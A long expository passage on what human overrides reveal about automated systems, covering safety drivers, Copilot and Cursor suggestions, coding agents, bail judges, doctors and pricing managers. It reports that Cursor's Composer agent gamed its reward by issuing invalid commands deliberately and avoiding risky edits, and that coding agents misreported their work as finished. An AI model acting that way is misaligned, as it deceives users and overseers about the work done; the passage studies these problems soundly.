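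During testing, companies must also report hard braking, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. These reports could in principle reveal some of the dangerous moments that the new definition of a takeover misses. But the requirement applies only to roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, and SFMTA points out that San Francisco has virtually no such roads apart from freeways. The DMV kept this threshold because it expects low-speed braking data to have little predictive value. As the agency also notes, a hard stop can reflect excellent driving or a failure to anticipate a danger, so braking data are no easier to interpret than takeovers.

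### Replaying the scene without the driver

These reports don't have to include what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. A company can estimate this by replaying the scene in a simulator. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all at Waymo, did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all with a safety driver.

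1. Take the car's log up to the takeover, with its position and speed and those of everyone nearby.
2. Put a simulated car in the same place at the same speed, and let the driving software continue as if the driver had not touched the controls.
3. Move the other road users, either along the paths they took in reality or according to a model of how they would react to the simulated car.
4. Count a simulated contact if the car touches anyone or anything, and estimate the likely injuries from the speeds and angle of impact.

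Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, of which 18 had happened and 29 occurred only in the simulations. They expected none of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. A record of real collisions alone would have left out more than 60% of these contacts, because the safety drivers had prevented them. Based on the simulations, the drivers prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles. This rate is much easier to interpret than a disengagement rate because it excludes takeovers that made no difference.

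However, the figure depends on how the simulator models other people. Suppose a van cuts in front of the car and the safety driver brakes. In the log, the van's driver sees the gap open and completes the manoeuvre. In the replay, the software brakes later. If the simulated van still follows its recorded path, the replay may show a contact that a real driver would have avoided by pulling back. If the simulator instead assumes that everyone reacts quickly, it will miss contacts with drivers who were looking at their phones. Changing the assumed reaction time by half a second could turn a contact into a near miss, even though the evidence from the road is the same.

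A replay can also repeat the software's perception errors. Suppose the software failed to detect a pedestrian, and the company rebuilds the scene from what the software detected. The simulated car then drives over an empty crossing without hitting anyone, and the safety driver who braked for the pedestrian seems overcautious. The override was valuable because the driver knew about something the software had missed. Engineers can guard against misjudging the driver by checking the raw camera footage and asking the driver what they saw.

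Waymo researchers later simulated crashes that had involved no automated car. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In both papers Waymo assesses its own software, and outsiders would need its logs and simulator to repeat the work.

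A company that trains its software on takeovers also needs to know which ones mattered. It can find this out for a single takeover by replaying the event, whereas other methods estimate unseen outcomes from data on many decision-makers.

### Drivers who own the car

California's reporting rules apply to cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time, which engineers classify as levels 3 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the owner has to watch the road throughout and is in effect an untrained safety driver. Owners are also trying to get somewhere, so they may take over because the car is slow to change lanes, because someone behind them has honked, or because they have reached their exit.

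Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put cameras in owners' Teslas to see why drivers took over from Autopilot. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they examined nearly 19,000 disengagements and separated responses to tricky situations from routine disengagements. They concluded that these owners had stayed alert enough to notice and handle the tricky situations, but warned that the result might not hold for other drivers or later versions of the system. Owners who agree to have cameras in their cars may well be more careful than most.

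Another study from the institute, *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), analysed where drivers looked before and after 290 takeovers by drivers. They looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, before taking over than afterwards. The sample contains only takeovers, so it leaves out moments when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

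A driver's failure to take over can't be read as approval of what the car is doing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most of the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. Because the investigators selected the crashes, these numbers don't show how often Autopilot users are inattentive.

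Automation bias of this kind makes a car look better. In the earlier example of 10,000 situations in which the car would crash ten times, if the driver watches the road only half of the time, takeovers fall from 509 to about 255, so the car seems to need help half as often. But the expected number of crashes rises from one to between five and six. A falling takeover rate could therefore mean that the software has improved or that drivers have stopped checking it. A company could tell which by recording where drivers were looking and counting an absence of takeovers in the car's favour only while their eyes were on the road.

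## Programmers who reject code suggestions

Code editors usually log keystrokes and clicks, not where the programmer is looking. So when a programmer doesn't use a suggestion, the log rarely shows whether they read it.

### What the editor records

GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, suggests code in grey text when the programmer pauses, and the programmer can insert it by pressing Tab. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the August 2022 version logged the time, features of the suggestion and the code before it, and whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, browsed alternatives or rejected it. Pressing Escape or typing anything that differed from the suggestion counted as a rejection. The editor plugin in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training assistants on user feedback, reports a rejection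 if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer has stepped away from the computer.

Behaviour that software reads as a judgement, although nobody gave one, is called implicit feedback. Suppose a programmer is writing a function that averages a list of prices, and the editor suggests the next line. The log can show the same rejection in four situations:

- The line is wrong, for instance because it divides by the wrong number.
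- The line is right, but the programmer is still deciding whether to use the median instead.
- The programmer is looking at the keyboard and types on without reading the line.
- The programmer reads the line, agrees with it, and types their own version with a different variable name.

Only the line with the wrong number contains an error. The programmer who is still thinking about the median got a correct suggestion too early, and the one looking at the keyboard never considered the suggestion.

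An acceptance can be just as ambiguous. If the log ends when the programmer presses Tab, a line that stays in the program for years looks the same as one the programmer deletes five seconds later.

### Programmers who labelled their own sessions

Mozannar and colleagues gave 21 programmers a coding task of up to 20 minutes. Right afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their session and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. They accepted 34% of roughly 1,000 suggestions, but the rate depended heavily on what they were doing at the time.

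| Activity while the suggestion was on screen | Suggestions accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Checking the suggestion | 80% |
| Thinking about what to write next | 12% |
| Writing an instruction for Copilot | 11% |
| Writing new code | 7% |
| Putting off the check until later | 98% |

Programmers can instruct Copilot by writing a comment that describes the code they want. Copilot made 234 suggestions while programmers were still writing these comments, and they rejected about 209, roughly three in ten of all rejections in the study. But 81% of their attempts to write an instruction ended with an accepted suggestion. Most of these programmers wanted Copilot's help, though not until they had finished writing their instructions.

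The labels have weaknesses. People who accepted a suggestion may be more likely to remember having checked it, and the 98% is unsurprising because "putting off the check" means accepting first by definition. Eleven of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot before. Still, a rejection by somebody checking the suggestion is clearly better evidence of an error than one by somebody in the middle of typing.

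### Staying silent when a rejection is likely

In a second study, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used rejections to decide when Copilot should stay silent. A suggestion costs the programmer time to check and saves time only if they accept it. It is worth showing if the chance of acceptance exceeds

P* = (time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

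Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes four seconds to check, tidying it up after accepting it takes another four, and writing the code by hand takes 20. The threshold is then 4/(20 − 4), or 25%.

The researchers couldn't predict these times well from the logs, so they focused on predicting the chance that a suggestion would be accepted. They had two weeks of data from 535 Microsoft programmers, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, their model rated the accepted one higher 78% of the time. A simpler model with no information about the suggestion itself did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of what leads to a rejection is therefore present before the assistant suggests anything. For example, a programmer who has just rejected 30 suggestions will probably reject the next one too.

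The programmer's activity matters even more. For the 21 programmers who had labelled their sessions, a model that used only the logs predicted their responses with 62% accuracy. Adding the activity labels raised this to 84%.

On past data, the filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. Programmers would normally accept 225 out of 1,000 suggestions. The aggressive setting hides 529, including 46 they would have accepted, so they accept 179 of the remaining 471. The acceptance rate rises from 22.5% to 38%, but programmers get fewer suggestions they want. The paper gives 45.6% instead of 38% because its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. GitHub later built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

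Hiding a code suggestion is less dangerous than hiding a warranted medical alert, since the programmer was about to write the code anyway. Rejections are also fairly good evidence of which suggestions to hide. If "wrong" means "unwelcome at this moment", a rejection shows that the suggestion was wrong whether the programmer objected to the code or the interruption.

If a model that predicts acceptance also chooses which code to suggest, it can end up offering very little, because people are more likely to accept one correct word than seven lines that might contain a mistake. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to rate the fragments. When the program already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-rated fragment for more than 60 problems came from the first fifth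 of the solution. For at least 40, it was just the first token, a word or symbol.

### What happens to accepted code

Programmers in the labelling study later edited 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting, and 53% of those they had accepted without checking. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommended measuring how many accepted suggestions remain after a set time, such as ten minutes.

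Newer studies can follow code for much longer. Most are about coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves in response to an instruction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. People deleted about 30% of the agents' code, and the agents overwrote another 8%, typically because a user had told them to redo it.

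In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in the joint ones and 0.12 in those people wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues suggest that vibe coders may scrutinise the agent's code less. The projects may also have differed, but if users kept more of the code because they checked it less, that is automation bias, and keeping more of it is not evidence that the code was better.

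Code usually enters a shared project through a pull request, a proposed change that others review before merging it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. With each pull request weighted equally, lines written by AI agents were 17% less likely than human-written lines to be modified at any given time after merging (hazard ratio 0.83).

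Other researchers have found that agents' code lasts about as long as human code, or less long. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method by running 88 analyses on code from 88 projects. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That fell to three once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. This adjustment matters because a developer who replaces a 1,000-line file has made one override, not 1,000.

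A developer who modifies a line may be fixing a bug, but may also be adding a feature to code that was correct. Rahman and colleagues found that simple keyword rules distinguished these cases poorly, with a kappa of 0.38 against human labels, while language models reached about 0.7. A line can also survive because nobody has noticed its bug. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) therefore tracks the flaws themselves, by scanning the latest version of each file for problems that an AI-written commit introduced. It matches them by type and surrounding code in case the lines have moved.

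### Training on the Tab key

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its suggestion model directly on what users accept and reject. The model, called Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company uses reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In their simplified example, the model gets +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

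0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which earns 0.15 on average, and withhold one with a 10% chance, which loses 0.15. At 25%, showing the suggestion makes no difference on average. That threshold would suit the programmer in the earlier example, who needs four seconds to check a suggestion.

By this rule, a suggestion is worth showing even if programmers would reject it 70% of the time. The tool's developers expect those rejections, just as safety drivers expect that most of their takeovers will not prevent an accident.

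The rule also ignores whether the code is correct. If 60% of programmers miss a subtle bug in a suggestion and accept it, the suggestion's expected reward is 0.35. A correct suggestion that appears while the programmer is busy with something else, and is accepted only 10% of the time, has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to show the buggy suggestion and withhold the correct one.

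Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes the size of a suggestion into account, which may counteract the preference for short fragments. The company trains on current behaviour by releasing a new version to users, collecting their responses and updating the model. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

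GitHub reported similar changes for Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which predict the programmer's next change anywhere in a file. The last column of the table multiplies the other two changes to estimate the change in the number of accepted suggestions, assuming all the percentages are relative to the previous model.

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
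| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Except in April, the acceptance rate was higher almost entirely because programmers saw fewer suggestions they would have rejected. They accepted about as many suggestions as before and were interrupted less often. That is an improvement for them, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code contained fewer errors.

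*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes using a large reasoning model to grade suggestions against written criteria, which staff kept updating. GitHub then used acceptance and hide rates to choose between finished models but, unlike Cursor, did not describe training the model directly on acceptances. It also found that some developers thought the assistant too eager while others wanted it to step in more often, so one programmer can find a suggestion unwelcome at a point when another would already have wanted it.

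In March 2026, Cursor extended its method to Composer, a coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor derives rewards from users' responses and produces a new version as often as every five hours. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

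Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent began to issue them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Fewer rejected edits can therefore mean that an agent has stopped attempting difficult ones, a case of the suppression bias that Singh and colleagues warned about in medicine.

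### What people object to when they correct an agent

People can override a coding agent by interrupting it, undoing its changes or telling it to follow a different plan. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. They pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users push back so often partly to steer the agent to the result they want.

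In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what people objected to. From 20,574 sessions, they extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer's pushback revealed a problem. An episode could have more than one kind of problem.

| Problem | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- |
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
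| It misreported its own work, for example by declaring it finished | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |

Most of these episodes did not involve faulty code. One agent interpreted a request for "pagination" as a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. The code may have worked perfectly, but the developer wanted numbered pages. Ambiguous or incomplete instructions at least partly caused 15% of the episodes.

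The conversation often doesn't reveal the cause. Tang and colleagues' software couldn't determine it in 27% of episodes, and two human annotators agreed on it only 65% of the time. The software initially extracted 29,896 episodes, but a second check rejected nearly half, some because the developer had never expressed dissatisfaction. Automated analysis can therefore report overrides that didn't happen, as well as misinterpret real ones.

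Chat logs can miss corrections, since developers who fix a line themselves without saying so leave nothing in the chat. Developers were most likely to take over and fix things themselves when an agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to remove.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%. Experienced users might notice more errors, or they might give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more errors. Either could produce the same interruption rate.

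| Per 100 turns | Turns that go wrong | Interruptions of wrong turns | Interruptions of good turns | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New user | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Experienced user who notices more errors | 10 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Experienced user with harder tasks | 33 | about 7 | about 2 | 6 |

Both experienced users interrupt about nine times, but only one of them is a better supervisor than the new user.

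Anthropic favours a third explanation, that people change how they supervise. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. People who approve every action can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run without approval, they have to stop it midway. Part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may therefore be overrides that users would previously have made by refusing approval.

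Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% because users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of the reasons in that last group shows that the agent made an error.

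How often people intervene can still track how often the AI is wrong when the users and the type of work stay roughly the same. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the staff had just become less careful, we wouldn't expect the success rate to rise.

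There is some evidence that skilled users are better at rescuing a session that runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and compares people doing similar kinds of work. In troubled sessions, experts reached a success confirmed by the transcript, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

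However, expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. Claude rated it from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Pushback from the user also counted as evidence that a session was in trouble. The same correction could therefore make the user look more expert and the session look worse, so it is hard to tell how much the corrections helped.

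As with medical alerts, a better test would also have reviewers judge the turns that users didn't interrupt, and would compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty.

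## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

A programmer can run a rejected line of code to find out whether it would have worked, and a carmaker can replay a driver's takeover in a simulator. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if she had released him. Such data have selective labels, meaning they show the outcome only for the option somebody chose. If an algorithm advises the judge, there are four possible cases, since the algorithm can recommend release or detention and the judge can follow or override it.

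| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Is it an override? | Do the data show whether release was safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Release | No | Yes |
| Release | Detain | Yes | No |
| Detain | Release | Yes | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | No | No |

If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he robs a shop, the court can see that she made a mistake, but if she detains him against its advice, the court can't find out whether release would have been safe. A court that checked only the overrides with a known outcome would therefore check only the lenient ones.

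The judge has the same gap in her own experience. If she believes that defendants without a phone number will disappear, and detains all of them, she could go 20 years without seeing a case that contradicts her. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) model a person who can override a machine and learns how accurate it is over a series of tasks. As Chen, Hu and Li (2022) summarise the result in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, this person may never learn whether the machine is better, because she never deliberately tests it. People can therefore become more confident in their overrides with experience even if the overrides don't improve.

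### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied a large American city where software rates the risk of what the researchers call misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the software recommended detention in about 16% of 37,855 cases. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

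Comparing misconduct rates alone would favour strict judges, since a judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct even if she is poor at assessing the rest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

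effect of a judge's discretion = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The result is zero for a judge who ranks people in the same order as the algorithm and overrides it only because she wants to release more of them. A positive result means a judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The algorithm's misconduct rate is hard to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, and their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues relied on how the court assigns cases. Defendants go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. If one judge released everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true rate for the whole group. No judge has to do exactly that, as long as some come close. The researchers plotted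 the 62 judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, the line reached 14.7%, the estimated misconduct rate if the court had released everybody. They repeated this for groups below different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The defendants' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

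### How far to trust the result

The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the share of judges who do worse than chance could plausibly be as low as 40%.

The estimate also implies, oddly, that the judges detained people who were safer than the ones they released. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is about 13 out of every 100 defendants. If releasing everyone would have raised that to 14.7, the 17 people in jail would have added only one or two cases, a misconduct rate of about 9%. But the estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and one point more would raise the 9% to about 15%, almost the same as for the people they released, so the judges' choices may have been close to random.

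The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm holds up better. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If they had made such assumptions about everyone in jail, without using the random assignment, the share could have been anywhere between 0% and 98%. Differences between judges also seem to reflect skill more than luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

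The method also assumes that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, which is the second premise of the argument from override to error. Bail is an unusually good setting for testing this premise because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, so the less accurate judges were probably not giving up accuracy for fairness. The researchers also compared judges within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education and severity of charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. They did not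 check for family ties, however, so a judge who releases a father because his children need him would still count as less skilled, even if she predicted the risk correctly.

Money bail is another complication, because a defendant who can't pay it stays in jail. The study counts him as detained even if the judge expected him to pay. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be misjudgments of what defendants could afford. The less skilled judges set money bail more often, and did especially badly when they set it.

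### What the better judges did differently

Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too noisy to show reliably which judges were in the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore formed a broader "high-skill" group, excluding only judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm. This group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

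The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the override rate again didn't predict the quality of the overrides. Years of experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict skill either, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. To show this, the researchers trained one model per group to imitate its decisions from those inputs alone. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The other judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they considered beyond those inputs made their decisions worse.

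In a field experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), recommendations from software that copied salespeople's past pricing increased a business's profits.

In the bail court, the less skilled judges were harsher on defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient than their colleagues towards defendants with a recorded aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which does predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant news. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

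In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race. They were also more likely to order supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. If treatment works, some of them may have looked better at predicting misconduct because they prevented it.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes. Most of what they knew beyond the algorithm's inputs was therefore on paper, where a better algorithm could have used it. The child-welfare screeners who recognized faulty risk scores had heard the call themselves, so the bail result may not apply to people with that kind of firsthand knowledge.

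Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees, and when doctors departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, differences between patients usually didn't justify it. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't apply.

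### Testing for knowledge the algorithm lacks

A person can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether people have such information, based on whether their decisions still predict outcomes among cases where the algorithm's inputs are identical.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard score rates these patients' risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30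 days, or was sent home and came back within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if none of these happened.

By this measure the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients in danger, compared with the doctors' 99%. A hospital that considered only accuracy might have replaced the doctors' judgement with the score.

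Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the decisions contained no information beyond those facts, the swaps should have created about as many errors as they removed. In 956 pairs the swap made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two was in danger. They had admitted the one in danger in 42 of these pairs, which would be very unlikely if they had been guessing. So no algorithm limited to these nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew.

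The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which the authors acknowledge is a weakness. A patient in a hospital bed may have a procedure they would not have had at home, and the admission then counts as correct. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who learn about students' interests and struggles in meetings and then decide whom to help. Here the decision is supposed to change the outcome. An adviser may know which students are likely to drop out and still be unable to help them, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expertise in choosing whom to help.

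Knowledge also can't improve a decision that it doesn't change. Suppose a hospital considers it five times as bad to send home a patient in danger as to admit one who is fine. It should then admit anyone with more than a one in six chance of being in danger. One patient has a 40% chance based on the score, and the doctor's examination will change that to either 70% or 20%. The examination is informative, but both figures are above one in six, so the hospital should admit the patient either way.

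Another patient's chance is 20%, and the examination will move it to 45% or 10%. At 10%, the patient should go home. Let a needless admission cost 1 and a dangerous discharge cost 5. Admitting this patient would have an expected cost of 0.9, and sending him home 0.5, so the examination saves 0.4 if it has this result. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this saving boundary regret, the loss from sticking to the algorithm's choice after learning what the person knows:

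boundary regret = value of the best action, given what the person knows − value of the algorithm's action, given the same knowledge

They prove that the average boundary regret, over everything the person might report, equals the value of asking.

To see how often the difference matters, Shah and colleagues combined a model that reads chest X-rays with the readings of five radiologists for five conditions. The readings added a good deal of information to the model's predictions. When needless treatment and missed illness were counted as equally bad, the cases in which a reading added more information also tended to be those in which it mattered more for the decision. The researchers then counted needless treatment as five times as bad as missed illness, so treatment was worthwhile only if the probability of illness was above five in six. With that weighting, the reading never changed the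 best decision in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. A hospital that tested only for expertise would pay for many second readings that could not affect a patient's treatment.

### Blocking overrides at random

A company can obtain the missing outcomes by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where most of the authors worked. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear can replace it with a deeper discount that applies in every country. They may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data, but they can't set a different discount for each country as the software does.

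The first experiment covered only price changes that looked bad in advance, because blocking useful ones would have cost Zalando money. The company's forecasts estimated the profit margin on each product at the manager's price and at the software's. The researchers ranked the managers' discounts by the difference and took the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days they blocked the discounts on a random subset of these products, without telling the managers. In the second experiment, the researchers blocked every kind of discount. It ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products.

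| Discounts that the researchers blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: forecast to do badly | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse half by forecast | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half by forecast | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% is less impressive than it looks because the starting profit was small. Under the managers' prices, one half of the products in the first experiment made a profit and the other half made a loss. The last row is more relevant to the value of human judgement. When the forecast favoured the managers' discounts, blocking them reduced profit by about a third. An average over all discounts would have hidden this because the good and bad ones largely cancelled out.

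The good discounts may not have come from knowledge of fashion. Zalando limits how far its software can change a price in one week and how deep a discount it can choose, in case a forecast is wrong. Managers can exceed these limits. Huelden and colleagues think this explains much of the benefit, because going beyond a limit is probably safe when the manager and the forecast both favour a deeper discount. In that case the software's forecast was right, and the override corrects a limit the company set.

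Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. A manager may cut the price of winter boots in January to avoid a full warehouse in March. Blocking the cut could raise profit during the experiment but lower it over the season.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found a similar split in a field experiment with merchants who could override a central planning system's advice. According to Chen and colleagues, the overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products in their growth stage, for which the system had little sales history. This fits the third premise, that the person has information or skill the system lacks. It also suggests that an override for a new product deserves more weight than one for a product that has sold for years.

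McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) note in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that Sun and colleagues (2022) used data on Alibaba warehouse packers and their departures from the software's instructions to make the packers comply more often. Some of those departures saved space and others wasted it, so compliance alone is a poor measure of success.

### Honouring some overrides and blocking others

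The obvious remedy after the Zalando experiments is to accept the overrides that are likely to help and block the rest. The company needs a way to predict which overrides will help and an experiment to show that the prediction works. Zalando already had margin forecasts, so the filter would have needed little extra engineering.

But the filter relies on the same forecast the manager is disputing. If she sets a jacket's price knowing that a singer wore it last night, a forecast that doesn't include this fact will rate her price as a mistake. The filter therefore works best on errors the software can recognise, such as using one discount for twelve different markets, and worst on overrides based on local knowledge. It also creates its own selective labels, because a company that blocks every override with a poor forecast can't see how any of them would have turned out. Letting a random few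 through would continue to provide that evidence.

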